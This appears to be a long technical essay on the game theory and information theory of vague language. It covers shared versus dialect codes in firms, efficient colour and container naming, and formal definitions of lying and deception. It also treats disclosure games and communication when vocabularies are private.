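*D* = Σ *p*ₖ *d*(*n*ₖ),

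where *p*ₖ is the probability of word *k*, *n*ₖ is the number of problems it covers, and *d* increases with that number.

We can prove that frequent problems should have narrow words by swapping two problems. Suppose a broad word covers a common problem and a narrow word covers a rare one. If the two problems change places, both words stay as broad as before, but the common problem now has the word with the lower cost. The total cost falls, so the original code was not the best.

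This loss depends only on a word's breadth, not on the distance between the states it covers. A word for {1,6} is as good as a word for {1,2}, so the categories need not be convex. Bauch notes that Joel Sobel recovered convex categories in 2015 by letting the loss depend on the state and the action instead.

Now let two salesmen report to one engineer. Each of the three can learn at most *K* words, and the engineer has to know both salesmen's codes. In this setting Crémer and colleagues prove their result against dialects, that both salesmen should use exactly the same code. They illustrate it with six problems and a limit of five words:

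- Salesman A: {1,4}, {2,5}, {3,6}
- Salesman B: {1,2,3}, {4,5,6}

The engineer needs all five words. If B borrows A's word {1,4}, B's words become {1,4}, {2,3} and {5,6}. The engineer still needs only five words, but each of B's words now covers two problems instead of three. Repeating such steps leads to a common code of five words, for example {1,4}, {2}, {3}, {5} and {6}. If all the problems are equally likely, the average number of problems left open falls from 2 for A and 3 for B to 1.33 for both. No step puts a problem under a broader word, so the argument works however much the salesmen's clients differ.

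Crémer and colleagues call this result "too strong", and they expect salesmen to share only some of their words if the engineer can learn more words than they can. For example, suppose there are four problems, two salesmen, A and B, who can each learn three words, and an engineer whose work equals the number of problems a word could refer to. Problems 1 to 4 make up 40, 40, 10 and 10 per cent of A's cases, and 40, 10, 10 and 40 per cent of B's. The best code for A is {1}, {2}, {3,4}, and the best for B is {1}, {4}, {2,3}. With these codes, the engineer's work averages 1.2 for each salesman. If the two have equally many clients, the best common code raises the average to 1.35. An engineer who can learn five words should therefore let them keep their own codes, which share only the word for problem 1.

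The result also depends on breadth being all that matters. For example, nine equally likely problems might form a grid of three rows and three columns, where the engineer needs to know the row for A's clients and the column for B's. If A has three words for the rows and B has three for the columns, the engineer always learns what is needed. In a common code of six words, at least two problems must share a word. They differ in row or column, so at least one salesman's reports will sometimes leave the engineer unsure. If there is also an emergency that both salesmen describe with the same word, the best use of seven words is a dialect, even if everyone can learn all seven.

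The theorem also assumes that somebody chooses the code for everyone. Crémer and colleagues summarise an earlier version of the paper in which individuals choose for themselves. In that version, the shared code favours whoever adopted it first, and too few people may learn it because they ignore how their learning it would benefit others. No single authority chose how the Army and the Air Force would use the word "aircraft", so the theorem gives no reason to expect that they would end up with one language or with two.

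In Crémer and colleagues' model, two services each have their own salesman and engineer. Together they can serve more clients, because a busy engineer can pass work to an idle one. The services can stay separate, adopt a common code, or keep their own codes and hire a translator. When a word covers several problems, the translator finds out which one the client has and reports it in the other service's code.

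Take the two firms from the three-problem example, one with mostly problem 3 and the other with mostly problem 1. Their own codes cost 1.4 per client, and the best common code costs 1.6. With a translator, suppose that each engineer handles 80 per cent of his own salesman's clients and takes the rest from the other service. The cost is then 1.48, because each code now has to serve a slightly more mixed set of clients. Suppose also that the services handle 10 clients apart and 13 together, that each client is worth 1, and that the translator costs 0.6. Which arrangement earns most depends on δ, the price of a unit of diagnosis:

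| Arrangement | Profit | Best when δ is |
|---|---|---|
| Common code | 13(1 − 1.6δ) | below about 0.38 |
| Translator | 13(1 − 1.48δ) − 0.6 | between about 0.38 and 0.46 |
| Separate services | 10(1 − 1.4δ) | above about 0.46 |

A vague common language is good enough when vagueness is easy to resolve. As resolving it gets harder, it becomes worth paying a translator so that the services can keep their specialised codes, and eventually they do better working separately. If the translator costs too much, hiring one is never the best option.

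Crémer and colleagues use this to explain why cheaper computing might lead firms to replace managers who act as interpreters with shared databases. One of their cases is the B-2 bomber, which four companies designed using one engineering database and an agreed technical "grammar". According to Nicholas Argyres, whose study they draw on, the grammar reduced the need for a single hierarchical authority. The case fits the model, but other changes in technology and management could have had the same effect.

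### How close human categories come to the best

Colour is a good test of whether real vocabularies resemble these optima, because the World Color Survey collected names for the same 330 colour chips from speakers of 110 languages in non-industrialised societies. *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution* (Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues, 2018) used these data and similar data for English to measure how efficiently each language names colours.

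Their measure does not fix the number of words. It treats detail as a cost, using a method called the *information bottleneck*. A vocabulary's complexity is the mutual information between the colour a speaker has in mind and the word she uses. Its accuracy is the mutual information between the word and the actual colour, which differs slightly from the colour in her mind because perception is imprecise. The best vocabularies minimise

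complexity − β × accuracy,

where β sets how much accuracy is worth. At β = 1 a single word for everything is best, and as β grows the best vocabulary approaches one word per chip.

The languages came close to the limit. On average, they fell 0.18 bits short of the best possible trade-off, and the best-fitting β was about 1.03, which gives accuracy only slightly more weight than simplicity. To check that the test was not too easy, Zaslavsky and colleagues made 39 artificial variants of each language by shifting all its categories around the circle of hues. For 93 per cent of the languages, the real system was more efficient than all its variants.

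However, two communities can both have languages that are close to optimally efficient and still divide colours differently. Small changes in β account for much of the variation between languages, including how many colour categories they have.

The best systems also have blurred boundaries, with some colours that no single word dominates, as do the real languages in the survey. An earlier measure of efficiency, which assumes sharp boundaries, fitted the naming data less well. The theory was less accurate for the simplest languages. It predicts that yellow should be among the first colours to get its own category, but the main categories in those languages correspond to black, white and red.

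One reason for caution is that the calculation depends on how often people talk about each colour, which Zaslavsky and colleagues estimated from the same naming data. They tested the estimate on languages they had left out of it, which reduces the risk of circularity. When they assumed instead that people talk about all colours equally often, the average shortfall rose to 0.24 bits. Both versions use the same frequencies for every language, and Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2026), in *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals*, name differences between cultures in what people need to talk about as a major open problem.

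Zaslavsky, Regier and colleagues (2019) found similar results for household containers. In *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding*, they analysed the names that Dutch and French speakers gave to 192 pictures of bottles, boxes and other containers. Monolingual speakers' naming fell short of the optimum by 0.16 in Dutch and 0.18 in French. Artificial systems that assigned the same names to shuffled containers fell short by an average of 0.29 and 0.31. Both languages came closer to the optimum than all 10,000 of their artificial counterparts.

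The study also included bilingual speakers, whose position was much like that of the engineer with two salesmen. Their Dutch and French naming patterns were more alike than those of Dutch and French monolinguals, but did not merge. Each pattern remained about as efficient as a monolingual's. The convergence made the combined system only 0.16 per cent less complex, so the pressure towards a single code seems weak, at least for containers. This finding is closer to a world of dialects than to the all-or-nothing result.

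Some later work has questioned the measure of complexity. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik point out that if each meaning always gets the same word, complexity depends only on how often people use each word. With six equally likely states, the pair of categories {1,2,3} and {4,5,6} has a complexity of 1 bit, and so does the pair {1,3,5} and {2,4,6}, although the second pair would be much less natural on a scale. So only the accuracy term can favour the convex categories. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik also review work by Bruneau-Bongard, Chemla and Brochhagen (2025), who found that adding exact synonyms to a language often leaves its measured complexity unchanged, even though speakers would have more words to learn.

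Researchers also disagree about whether convexity can explain the same facts more simply. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik report that Koshevoy and Szymanik used a different measure of efficiency in 2025 and found that convexity predicted how close a system was to the optimum better than either bottleneck quantity did alone. Imel and Zaslavsky found in 2026 that efficiency distinguished real colour systems from artificial ones better than convexity did, and that convexity added little. Neither property implies the other. Imel and Zaslavsky's comparison bears more directly on human languages because it tests which property sets them apart.

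A language can be nearly optimal without having been shaped by pressure to communicate well. Some historical evidence for such pressure comes from Nafaanra, a language of Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire. Researchers compared its colour terms at two times 40 years apart and found that it had gained terms and made finer distinctions while staying nearly optimal. A language drifting at random could easily have moved away from the optimum.

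Simulations suggest several ways in which efficient categories could have arisen, though they cannot establish how human ones did. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, trained neural networks to play a colour-discrimination game, and the networks' vocabularies had trade-offs much like those of human languages. The result depended on the messages being discrete, so human biology may not be necessary. Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023), in *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, combined communication with learning, in which each generation of networks learns from the previous one. The combination produced efficient and human-like systems more clearly than either process alone.

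Data on whole languages also hide differences between individual speakers. Zaslavsky and colleagues averaged each language's speakers into one representative speaker, so a blurred boundary in their data can mean that individuals hesitate or that they disagree with each other. The Hadza, a hunter-gatherer people of Tanzania, disagree a great deal. *Hadza Color Terms Are Sparse, Diverse, and Distributed* reports that the average person named only about half of 23 coloured tiles, and that each tile received about eight different terms across speakers. Somali speakers named 88 per cent of the tiles but, as a group, also used about eight terms for each.

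The speakers' categories were more alike than their words. When a Hadza speaker used one term for a group of tiles, the whole group fell within a single category common to the world's languages 74 per cent of the time. For Somali speakers, the figure was 85 per cent. Much of the disagreement was therefore about labels, which people can resolve by learning each other's words. But in an equilibrium the receiver already knows how the sender uses her words, and a listener who might hear any of eight terms for the same tile cannot assume he knows this.

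## What makes a report truthful when a word has two boundaries

There are at least four standards by which we can judge a sender's statement:

- It is *true by the sender's meaning* if the state falls inside her boundaries for the word.
- It is *true by the receiver's meaning* if the state falls inside his.
- It *produces accurate beliefs* if it brings the receiver's beliefs closer to the actual state.
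- It *produces good actions* if he then does at least as well as he would have done after any other message she could have sent.

Whether a report is true by the sender's or the receiver's meaning depends only on the state and the boundaries, but the receiver's beliefs and actions also depend on what he knows about the sender's usage. Suppose the receiver calls a number "high" only from 0.7 upwards, but knows that the sender starts at 0.5. If she calls 0.65 "high", her statement is false by his meaning, yet he correctly concludes that the number is between 0.5 and 1. The standards conflict more seriously when he does not know her boundary.

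### One scale, two boundaries

Suppose a number is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The sender sees it and says "low" or "high". The receiver then picks a number, and both agents lose the square of the distance between that pick and the true number. The sender divides "low" from "high" at 0.5, but the receiver thinks the boundary is at 0.7. After "low", the receiver therefore picks 0.35, the middle of the range from 0 to 0.7, and after "high" picks 0.85.

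If she switches words at *b*, the expected loss is

*L*(*b*) = ∫₀ᵇ (*x* − 0.35)² d*x* + ∫ᵇ¹ (*x* − 0.85)² d*x* ≈ 0.0258 + (*b* − 0.6)²/2.

If she speaks truly by her own meaning (*b* = 0.5), the expected loss is about 0.0308. The loss is exactly the same if she speaks truly by his (*b* = 0.7), because both boundaries are 0.1 from the best switching point. The tie depends on her boundary being in the middle of the scale. If it were at 0.4, speaking truly by it would give a loss of about 0.0458.

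The most helpful sender switches at 0.6, halfway between his two answers, and the loss falls to about 0.0258. Between 0.5 and 0.7, whatever she says is true by one meaning and false by the other:

| Number | Word | Sender's meaning | Receiver's meaning | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | "low" | false | true | 0.04 |
| 0.55 | "high" | true | false | 0.09 |
| 0.65 | "low" | false | true | 0.09 |
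| 0.65 | "high" | true | false | 0.04 |

To be as helpful as possible, she has to call 0.55 "low", which is false by her own meaning, and 0.65 "high", which is false by his.

Whether "high" gives him accurate beliefs about 0.65 depends on how we measure accuracy. "High" makes him certain that the number is at least 0.7, which rules out the truth, whereas "low" would have left it open. But "high" is better if we measure how close his beliefs are to the truth. The average squared distance between 0.65 and the numbers he considers possible is 0.11 before he hears anything, 0.05 after "high" and 0.13 after "low". By this measure, "low" leaves him further from the truth than silence would, although it is true by his own meaning of the word.

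The helpful code suits only one decision. Suppose the receiver also uses the word to decide whether the number exceeds a legal limit of 0.7. A sender who keeps to his meaning never misleads him about that. The helpful sender misleads him one time in ten, and a sender who keeps to her own meaning misleads him one time in five. A sender who does not know what he will do with the word, or whom he will repeat it to, has a good reason to use it his way.

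So far he has gone on answering as if the boundary were at 0.7. If he notices that she switches at 0.6, he will move his answers to 0.3 and 0.8. Her best switching point is then 0.55, his next answers are 0.275 and 0.775, and so on. For any boundary *b*, his best answers are *b*/2 and (1 + *b*)/2, and the point halfway between them is

*b*′ = *b*/2 + 1/4, so *b*′ − 0.5 = (*b* − 0.5)/2.

The boundary's distance from 0.5 halves each round, and the loss falls towards 1/48, or about 0.0208, the lowest loss possible with two words. They could have reached that loss in one step if she had kept her boundary at 0.5 and he had learned it. Her helpfulness slows them down here, but only because her original boundary happened to be the best one. A stubborn sender with a boundary of 0.4 would keep the loss at about 0.0233.

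### A receiver with no concept of the danger

In the earlier example, where state 3 was dangerous, checking reduced the payoff by 1 and failing to check in state 3 reduced it by 10, so an informed receiver who heard nothing always checked.

Suppose the receiver has never heard of the danger. All six states are alike in every respect he knows about, and he calls all of them "normal". The sender uses the word in the same way and truthfully tells him that things are normal. He never checks, and his expected loss is 10/6, or about 1.67. Even with a true report, he is worse off than a receiver who knows about the danger and gets no report.

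He would have lost just as much if the sender had said nothing, so the word "normal" did not cause the harm. He lacks a concept, and none of the words he already has will supply it. If she explains the danger, he will check every time, and his loss will fall to 1. If she also teaches him a word for state 3, it will fall to 1/6. She could also bring it down to 1/6 by saying "check" in state 3 and nothing otherwise, provided he does as he is told. He would then act as well as possible, but he still would not know what he was checking for.

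Economists call this condition *unawareness*, and it differs from having coarse information. A receiver whose partition has a single cell, {1,2,3,4,5,6}, does not know whether the state is 3. But he knows that he doesn't know, because he would not know in any state in the cell, so he can give the danger a probability of 1/6 and decide to check. An ordinary partition cannot represent someone to whom the question has never occurred.

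The economists Aviad Heifetz, Martin Meier and Burkhard Schipper dealt with this by using several state spaces instead of one, some more detailed than others. Each state in a more detailed space corresponds to a state in a less detailed one that leaves some features out. The unaware receiver reasons in a space that leaves out the danger. In that space, "the state is dangerous" is neither true nor false, so he believes neither it nor its negation.

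Messages also affect the unaware receiver differently. A receiver with coarse information uses a message to rule out some states, then updates the probabilities of the rest by Bayes' rule. The unaware receiver has no probability for the danger to update, so the message has to introduce the possibility. Even the question "Have you thought about the danger?" can do that, and it can save him 2/3 on average although it gives no information about which state has occurred. He does not need to get the probability right, because checking is worthwhile whenever he thinks the danger is more than 10 per cent likely.

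### Lying, misleading and deceiving

Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, defines lying without reference to the receiver. For every set of states, there is a message commonly understood to mean "the state is in this set". The message is true if the actual state is in the set and a lie if it is not. It is the whole truth if the set contains only the actual state.

Between 0.5 and 0.7 the sender and receiver don't share a common understanding, so the definition has to change. We could judge the sender by her own meaning. The helpful sender then lies when she calls 0.55 "low", while a sender who calls it "high", knowing that the receiver will misunderstand, does not lie. Alternatively, we could build on Sobel's remark that messages without an accepted meaning are neither true nor lies. We could say that "high" has an accepted meaning only where both boundaries put a value in the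 same category, so nobody can lie about 0.55 with either word.

Ordinary usage seems closer to judging the sender by her own meaning. Sobel describes an experiment in which Coleman and Kay asked people to rate eight stories that varied in whether a statement was false, whether the speaker believed it was false, and whether the speaker meant to deceive. All three affected whether people called the statement a lie, but the speaker's belief mattered most. This does not settle the case of a speaker who believes her statement is true as she uses the words but false as her listener uses them.

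For deception, Sobel compares the beliefs that a message produces with those that another available message would have produced. Let μ(· | *m*) be the receiver's beliefs after message *m*. The message is *deceptive* in state θ if there is another message *n* that leaves θ possible, and

μ(· | *m*) = *p*μ(· | *n*) + (1 − *p*)ρ,

where *p* is at least 0 and less than 1, and ρ is a set of beliefs that gives θ no probability. In other words, *m* leaves the receiver with the beliefs he would have had after *n*, diluted with falsehood. Sobel calls a message *damaging* if another message would have led the receiver to an action that was better for him in that state.

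Calling 0.55 "high" is both deceptive and damaging, although it is true by the sender's meaning. Calling 0.65 "high" is deceptive but not damaging, because it rules out the truth but still leads to the better answer. Calling 0.65 "low" is damaging but not deceptive. Sobel proves a close link between deception and damage for receivers who gain only by choosing the one right action for each state. The link fails in the number example, where the receiver also gains from actions that are nearly right. Sobel suggests that a definition that accounted for the distance between states might restore it.

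Whether the sender deceives the receiver depends on how she expects him to interpret her. If she thinks he shares her boundary at 0.5, she does not deceive him by calling 0.55 "high", even though he ends up with a false belief. Sobel also proves that in an equilibrium of a common-interest game, the sender's messages are never damaging. The damage at 0.55 therefore comes entirely from the receiver's mistake about her boundary.

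The definition exempts cases in which no message could make the unaware receiver think the true state possible. Oddly, this means that saying "normal" in state 3 does not deceive him if the sender has no way to explain the danger, but does as soon as she can. Calling it deceptive seems right when one sentence would be enough to explain the danger, but harsh when she knows a thousand things he has never thought of and has time to mention three.

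Consumer protection law combines several of the standards. According to Sobel, the US Federal Trade Commission's guidelines treat a practice as deceptive only if it misleads a consumer who acts reasonably and has a material effect. Omitting information can be enough. The test uses the meaning a reasonable receiver would give the word, which may differ from a particular receiver's.

The philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed a definition of deception that also covers animals, which may have no intentions. A signal is misleading if it lowers the probability of the actual state or raises the probability of any other state. A misleading signal is deceptive if the sender sends it systematically and benefits at the receiver's expense. Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, object that this makes far too many signals misleading. Suppose a ball is under one of three cups,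 and you lift one and find nothing. The probability that the ball is under each of the other two rises from 1/3 to 1/2. One of those cups is empty, so by Skyrms's definition you have been misled, even though you have learned something.

The objection is especially serious for agents with coarse categories. If the sender says "low" in state 2, and both sides take it to mean {1,2,3}, the receiver's probabilities for states 1 and 3 rise from 1/6 to 1/3. By Skyrms's definition this report is misleading, as is almost any true report that leaves more than one state open. Fallis and Lewis prefer to call a signal misleading only if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate overall, which "low" in state 2 does not.

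Fallis and Lewis compare the receiver's beliefs with those he had before the message, while Sobel compares them with those he could have had after a different message. If a sender could say "3" but says only "low", Sobel's definition counts this as deception, whereas Fallis and Lewis would call it withholding information. *Skyrms on the Possibility of Universal Deception* (2015) likewise argues that such signals leave the receiver less well informed than he could have been, without misleading him. Sobel's comparison has an advantage for agents whose vocabularies differ, because it takes into account what the sender was able to say, so a sender who has only the words "low" and "high" does not deceive anyone by being vague.

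Both approaches have trouble when everyone expects a signal to be misused. Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* imitate the mating flashes of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that respond. Once the males' responses have adapted to how often this happens, the flash raises the probabilities of a mate and a predator in the same proportion. Fallis and Lewis accept that the flash is then no longer misleading, though it still seems deceptive to them. In *Animal deception and the content of signals*, they offer a different account of what signals mean, under which mimicry does mislead. The online essay *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* asks whether the predator's flash stops being deceptive once the prey have "priced in" its use. It does if accurate beliefs are the only standard. To keep calling the flash false, we need a meaning that does not change with how senders use it.

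In *Deception as Cooperation*, Martínez argues that we should judge whole codes instead of single signals. He considers a three-state game from Skyrms in which the two sides' interests partly differ, and constructs a code that is a fair compromise between them. Neither side could do better under another code unless the other did worse. Yet one of the code's signals, when sent in state 2, lowers the probability of state 2 from 1/3 to 0.3. The signal is deceptive by Skyrms's definition and misleading by Fallis and Lewis's test.

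The helpful sender who switches at 0.6 fits this argument well. Her "high" at 0.65 looks bad on its own, but it belongs to the code that serves the receiver best, given how he reads her. I would still judge single statements, because receivers often use them outside that code. If the receiver hears "high" at 0.65 and tells a third person that the number is above 0.7, he says something false, and the quality of the code doesn't help that person.

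### Meanings that exist before the game

We cannot tell from an equilibrium alone whether anyone is lying. As in the lantern game, swapping the messages and the responses to them gives another equilibrium with the same outcomes, and Sobel points out that the sender may tell the truth in one and lie in the other. We can tell which is which only by giving the messages a meaning from outside the game.

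Blume (2022), in *Meaning in Communication Games*, starts from a language that exists before the game. The language assigns to each message the action the receiver would take if he interpreted it literally. The sender works out her best strategy against that literal receiver and sets aside any messages she does not use. She then works out the receiver's best response to her strategy, her own best response to that, and so on. If the process settles on one pair of strategies, those strategies form a *language equilibrium* once the unused messages are back in the game. If it cycles, Blume widens the set of strategies just enough to contain an equilibrium. The sender does all this reasoning in her head before she speaks, so it is not a model of learning.

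Blume's games have finitely many states and actions, but the same reasoning applies to the number example. The literal receiver answers 0.35 or 0.85, the sender responds by switching words at 0.6, and the boundary then moves to 0.55, 0.525 and on towards 0.5. The agents' reasoning leads to a different meaning from the receiver's original one, even though they want the same thing.

This could not happen in a common-interest game with what Blume calls a *rich* shared language, which has a message for every action. Blume proves that every language equilibrium of such a game gives both sides the highest possible payoff, and that the receiver takes every message he hears literally. The sender names the best action. The number example has only two words for a continuum of actions, so literal use is not the best use and the boundary drifts.

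It also matters whose literal meaning the process starts from. Blume starts from the receiver's, while an earlier model by Vincent Crawford, which Blume discusses, starts from a truthful sender. When the two sides share a language, the choice makes little difference to what counts as literal. In the number example, starting from the sender's meaning puts the boundary at 0.5 immediately, while starting from the receiver's takes endless rounds of halving. Both end at 0.5 because two words have only one best boundary. On the rectangle that was not quite square, where two divisions were stable, starting from different meanings could leave the agents with different languages.

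Blume represents an imperfectly shared language by a *translation*, which turns each message the sender sends into the one the receiver gets. If the two have common interests and a rich language whose translations only permute the messages, they can communicate as long as the sender knows the translation, because she can choose the message that will arrive as the one she wants. If only the receiver knows it, communication may fail. Blume gives an example with two states and two messages, in which the sender thinks the messages are as likely as not to arrive swapped. Neither message looks better to her, so she may settle on sending the same one in both states. Her message then tells the receiver nothing about the state, even though he can decode it perfectly.

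When interests differ, literal meaning can survive in a distorted form. One of Blume's games has four states, and in each the receiver wants an action one step higher than the sender does. Messages literally request actions. In equilibrium, the sender requests action 1 in states 1, 2 and 3, and the receiver responds with action 3. In state 4 she requests action 2, and he responds with action 5. The receiver learns something from her requests but never takes the action she literally requests.

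### True statements in a limited language

In a *disclosure game*, the sender can withhold information but cannot say anything false. Suppose a product's quality is a whole number from 1 to 6, all equally likely, and the seller wants the buyer's estimate to be as high as possible. A seller with quality 6 will prove it. A silent seller's quality is then at most 5, so a seller with quality 5 will prove it too, and so on down the scale. Only a seller with quality 1 has nothing to gain by speaking. Economists call this process *unravelling*.

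Unravelling requires a language that can express each quality level. If the only permitted statements are "low" for {1,2,3} and "high" for {4,5,6}, unravelling stops after one step. The buyer estimates 5 after "high" and 2 otherwise, and a seller with quality 6 cannot show that the product is better than one with quality 4. By Sobel's definition, nobody has deceived the buyer, because no more accurate message was available.

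Unravelling can also fail when the language is rich enough but the receiver has few actions. Shishkin, Titova and Zhang (2026), in *Withholding Verifiable Information*, give the example of a buyer who can buy nothing, a product, or the product with an add-on. Quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The buyer wants the product if its expected quality is at least 1/2, and the add-on too if it is at least 3/4. The seller earns 0.5 from the product alone and 1 from the bundle. In the seller's best equilibrium, one message is "the quality is between 1/4 and 5/16 or above 11/16". The average quality in that set is exactly 3/4, so the buyer takes the bundle.

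When the quality is 0.3, the seller's statement is true and the buyer draws the right conclusion from it, but he buys a bundle when he should buy nothing. Under Fallis and Lewis's approach, the statement would not be misleading, because it rules out only false possibilities. But it is deceptive by Sobel's definition, because the seller could have disclosed the exact quality. The same game also has an equilibrium in which the seller reveals everything, so a rule against false statements does not determine how much the buyer will learn.

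*Simple versus rich language in disclosure games* compares two languages in a game where the sender may be uninformed and the receiver may be naive. In the simple language, an informed sender can reveal either the exact state or nothing. In the rich language, an informed sender can name any closed interval that contains the state. Informed senders and strategic receivers do better on average with the rich language, while uninformed senders and naive receivers do better with the simple one.

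The product example suggests why vagueness hurts naive buyers. A seller with quality 3 can truthfully say "between 3 and 6". A strategic buyer suspects that the quality is 3, because a seller with a better product could have named a higher minimum. A naive buyer takes the average, 4.5. In the simple language, the seller's best option would have been to stay silent, and the naive buyer would have estimated 3.5.

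A rule that permits only true statements has to specify whose boundary decides what is true. Suppose a regulator uses the seller's boundary, so that "high" means {4,5,6}, but the buyer thinks it means {5,6}. The rule lets a seller with quality 4 say "high", and the buyer will estimate 5.5. The buyer's average squared error over all six qualities is about 0.92. If the regulator uses the buyer's boundary instead, every statement is true as the buyer understands it, but the average error is still 0.92 because "low" now covers four qualities. If the regulator keeps the seller's boundary and makes sure the buyer knows where it is, the error falls to 0.67.

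## When neither side knows the other's vocabulary

A receiver who knows where the sender draws the boundaries between categories can allow for them when interpreting a message. *Language Barriers* (Blume and Board, 2009) studies agents who lack that knowledge. In its model, each agent has what later work calls a *language type*, which specifies the messages the agent can send and the received messages it can tell apart. The type is private, so a sender knows which words she has, but the receiver knows only how likely each vocabulary is.

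This is one way to fill the gap that the helicopter case exposed in the standard game. In equilibrium the receiver still knows the sender's strategy, but a strategy now specifies a message for every combination of state and vocabulary. He therefore knows how a sender with two words would use them and how a sender with one word would use it, but not which of these senders he is listening to.

Blume and Board follow Lewis in giving each message two meanings. Its *indicative meaning* is the set of states in which the sender uses it, and its *imperative meaning* is the action it induces. One lantern can mean "the British are coming by land" or "send the defenders to the road", and in Lewis's game either reading will do. When vocabularies are private, a message's indicative meaning can vary with the sender's vocabulary, and its imperative meaning can vary with what the receiver can tell apart.

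The examples and proofs that follow come from the 2009 working paper. The published version, *Language Barriers* (*Econometrica*, 2013), uses "indeterminacy of meaning" for messages that mix information about the state with information about language competence, and its abstract calls this indeterminacy optimal. The abstract also makes the stronger claim that communication may be severely impaired even when it is common knowledge that everyone's competence is adequate.

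### A word that may be missing

In the earlier game, the receiver guesses a number between 0 and 1, and both sides lose the squared error. The sender always has a first word, which could be silence. She has a second word with probability *p*, and only she knows whether she has it.

A sender with one word has to use it for every number. A sender with both uses the first word below some cutoff *c* and the second word above it. When the receiver hears the second word, he knows that she had both, so he picks the middle of the upper range:

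*a*₁ = (1 + *c*)/2.

The first word has two possible explanations. With probability 1 − *p* the sender had no other word, and then the number averages 1/2. With probability *pc* she had both words and chose this one, and then it averages *c*/2. The receiver's best answer weights the two averages by these probabilities:

*a*₀ = [(1 − *p*) × 1/2 + *pc* × *c*/2] / [(1 − *p*) + *pc*].

At the cutoff the sender must be indifferent between the two answers, so *c* lies halfway between them, which gives *a*₀ = (3*c* − 1)/2. Setting the two expressions for *a*₀ equal and multiplying out leaves

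2*pc*² + (3 − 4*p*)*c* − 2(1 − *p*) = 0,

whose only positive solution is

*c* = (4*p* + √(9 − 8*p*) − 3)/(4*p*).

If the second word is available half the time, the cutoff is about 0.618 and the answers are about 0.427 and 0.809.

The answer 0.427 is not ideal for either kind of sender. After hearing the first word, the receiver would pick 0.5 if he knew that the sender had only that word, and 0.309 if he knew that she had both. He thinks there is a 62 per cent chance that she had only that word, so he picks a number in between. This pulls his answer towards the middle, which makes the first word a good choice for numbers a little above 0.5. A sender with both words therefore raises her cutoff, even though she doesn't have the limitation that he is allowing for.

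The expected losses for *p* = 0.5 show how much each adjustment matters:

| Cutoff of a sender with both words | Receiver's answers | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| None (babbling) | 0.5 | 0.0833 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 and 0.75, as if she always had both words | 0.0833 |
| 0.5 | 0.417 and 0.75, allowing for a missing word | 0.0625 |
| 0.618 | 0.427 and 0.809 (equilibrium) | 0.0608 |
| Depends on vocabulary | Best ones, if he knows her vocabulary | 0.0521 |

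A receiver who takes the first word at face value does no better than one who ignores both words, because his losses with senders who have one word cancel his gains with senders who have two. Most of the improvement comes from the receiver's averaging, and the sender adds little by shifting the cutoff.

Blume and Board give the everyday example of "dark red". A speaker whose vocabulary we do not know may call something maroon "dark red" only because they lack the word "maroon".

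In a second example, both sides are uncertain. The sender always has "low" and "high" and has "middle" half the time. The receiver sometimes finds out which words she has, but she does not know whether he has. If he finds out half the time, a sender with all three words says "low" for values up to about 0.347, slightly above the one third that would be best if he always knew. A receiver who knows that she has three words answers "low" with about 0.17, and one who does not know her vocabulary answers with about 0.22. She cannot predict which answer she will get, even though both know the equilibrium.

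### Why the best plan blurs meaning

Blume and Board prove that, under fairly general conditions on payoffs, agents with common interests do best by using words that mean different things from different senders. In the best equilibrium, every sender uses every word she has, and each of her words gets a different response.

To see why, suppose that a sender with both words only ever uses the second. The first word then comes only from senders who have no other word, and the receiver answers 0.5 to both words. Now let the sender with both words switch to the first word for numbers below 0.2. This changes nobody's payoff as long as the receiver's answers stay the same. Then let the receiver lower his answer to the first word from 0.5 to 0.49. This answer is better for the numbers below 0.2, which reduces the expected loss by about 0.0008. It is slightly worse for senders with one word, because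 0.5 was the best answer for them. But the loss from a small move away from the best answer grows only with the square of the distance, so this adds just 0.00005.

The same calculation works for any idle word. Suppose the senders who already use it do so with total probability *A*, and the reassigned states have probability *B* and lie an average distance *d* from the old answer. If the receiver moves his answer by ε towards the reassigned states, the expected loss changes by

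(*A* + *B*)ε² − 2*Bd*ε.

This is negative for a small enough ε. Any plan that leaves a word unused can therefore be improved, so the best plan uses every word.

Meanings blur when the receiver does not know which words the sender has. If two senders' vocabularies differ by a single word, the sender with the extra word uses it in some states where the other must use a shared word. That shared word therefore covers more states when the other sender uses it. The receiver's best response to the word depends on who is speaking, but the receiver cannot tell and has to compromise.

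The agents could avoid this blurring only by using words that convey nothing. In the two-word example, the receiver can respond ideally to the first word from both kinds of sender only if the second word conveys nothing, which means babbling and a loss of 0.0833 instead of 0.0608. Blurring is therefore the best use of the words the sender has, but the loss would fall by a further 0.0087 if the receiver knew which words those were.

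### Words the receiver cannot tell apart

A receiver's competence can also be private. Blume and Board represent it as a partition of the messages rather than the states, and the receiver must respond the same way to every message in a cell.

Suppose the sender has "low", "middle" and "high", and the receiver cannot tell "middle" from "high" with probability *p*. In one equilibrium she says "low" up to a cutoff *c* and divides the rest of the scale equally between the other two words. The cutoff satisfies

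*c*/(1 − *c*) = √(1 + 3*p*)/2,

so it rises from 1/3, when the receiver always understands, towards 1/2, when he never does. At *p* = 0.5 it is about 0.442. "High" gets an answer of 0.86 from a receiver who understands it and 0.72 from one who does not. If the sender knew that this receiver could tell the words apart, she would stop saying "low" at 0.401, and if she knew that he could not, she would go on to 0.471. Here the imperative meaning is the one that blurs.

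The expected loss depends on which words name which states. The same game has an equilibrium in which the two confusable words name the bottom and top thirds of the scale and the third word names the middle. A receiver who confuses the two then learns nothing from any message. At *p* = 0.5 the expected loss is about 0.046, compared with 0.016 when the confusable words name neighbouring ranges.

The rule that every word gets used does not carry over to receivers. Blume and Board's counterexample has four words, and almost every receiver confuses the fourth with one of the other three, each equally often. A sender who used the fourth word would have almost no idea which of three quite different answers she would get, so she does better to leave it out. An extra word in the sender's vocabulary helps only if enough receivers can recognise it.

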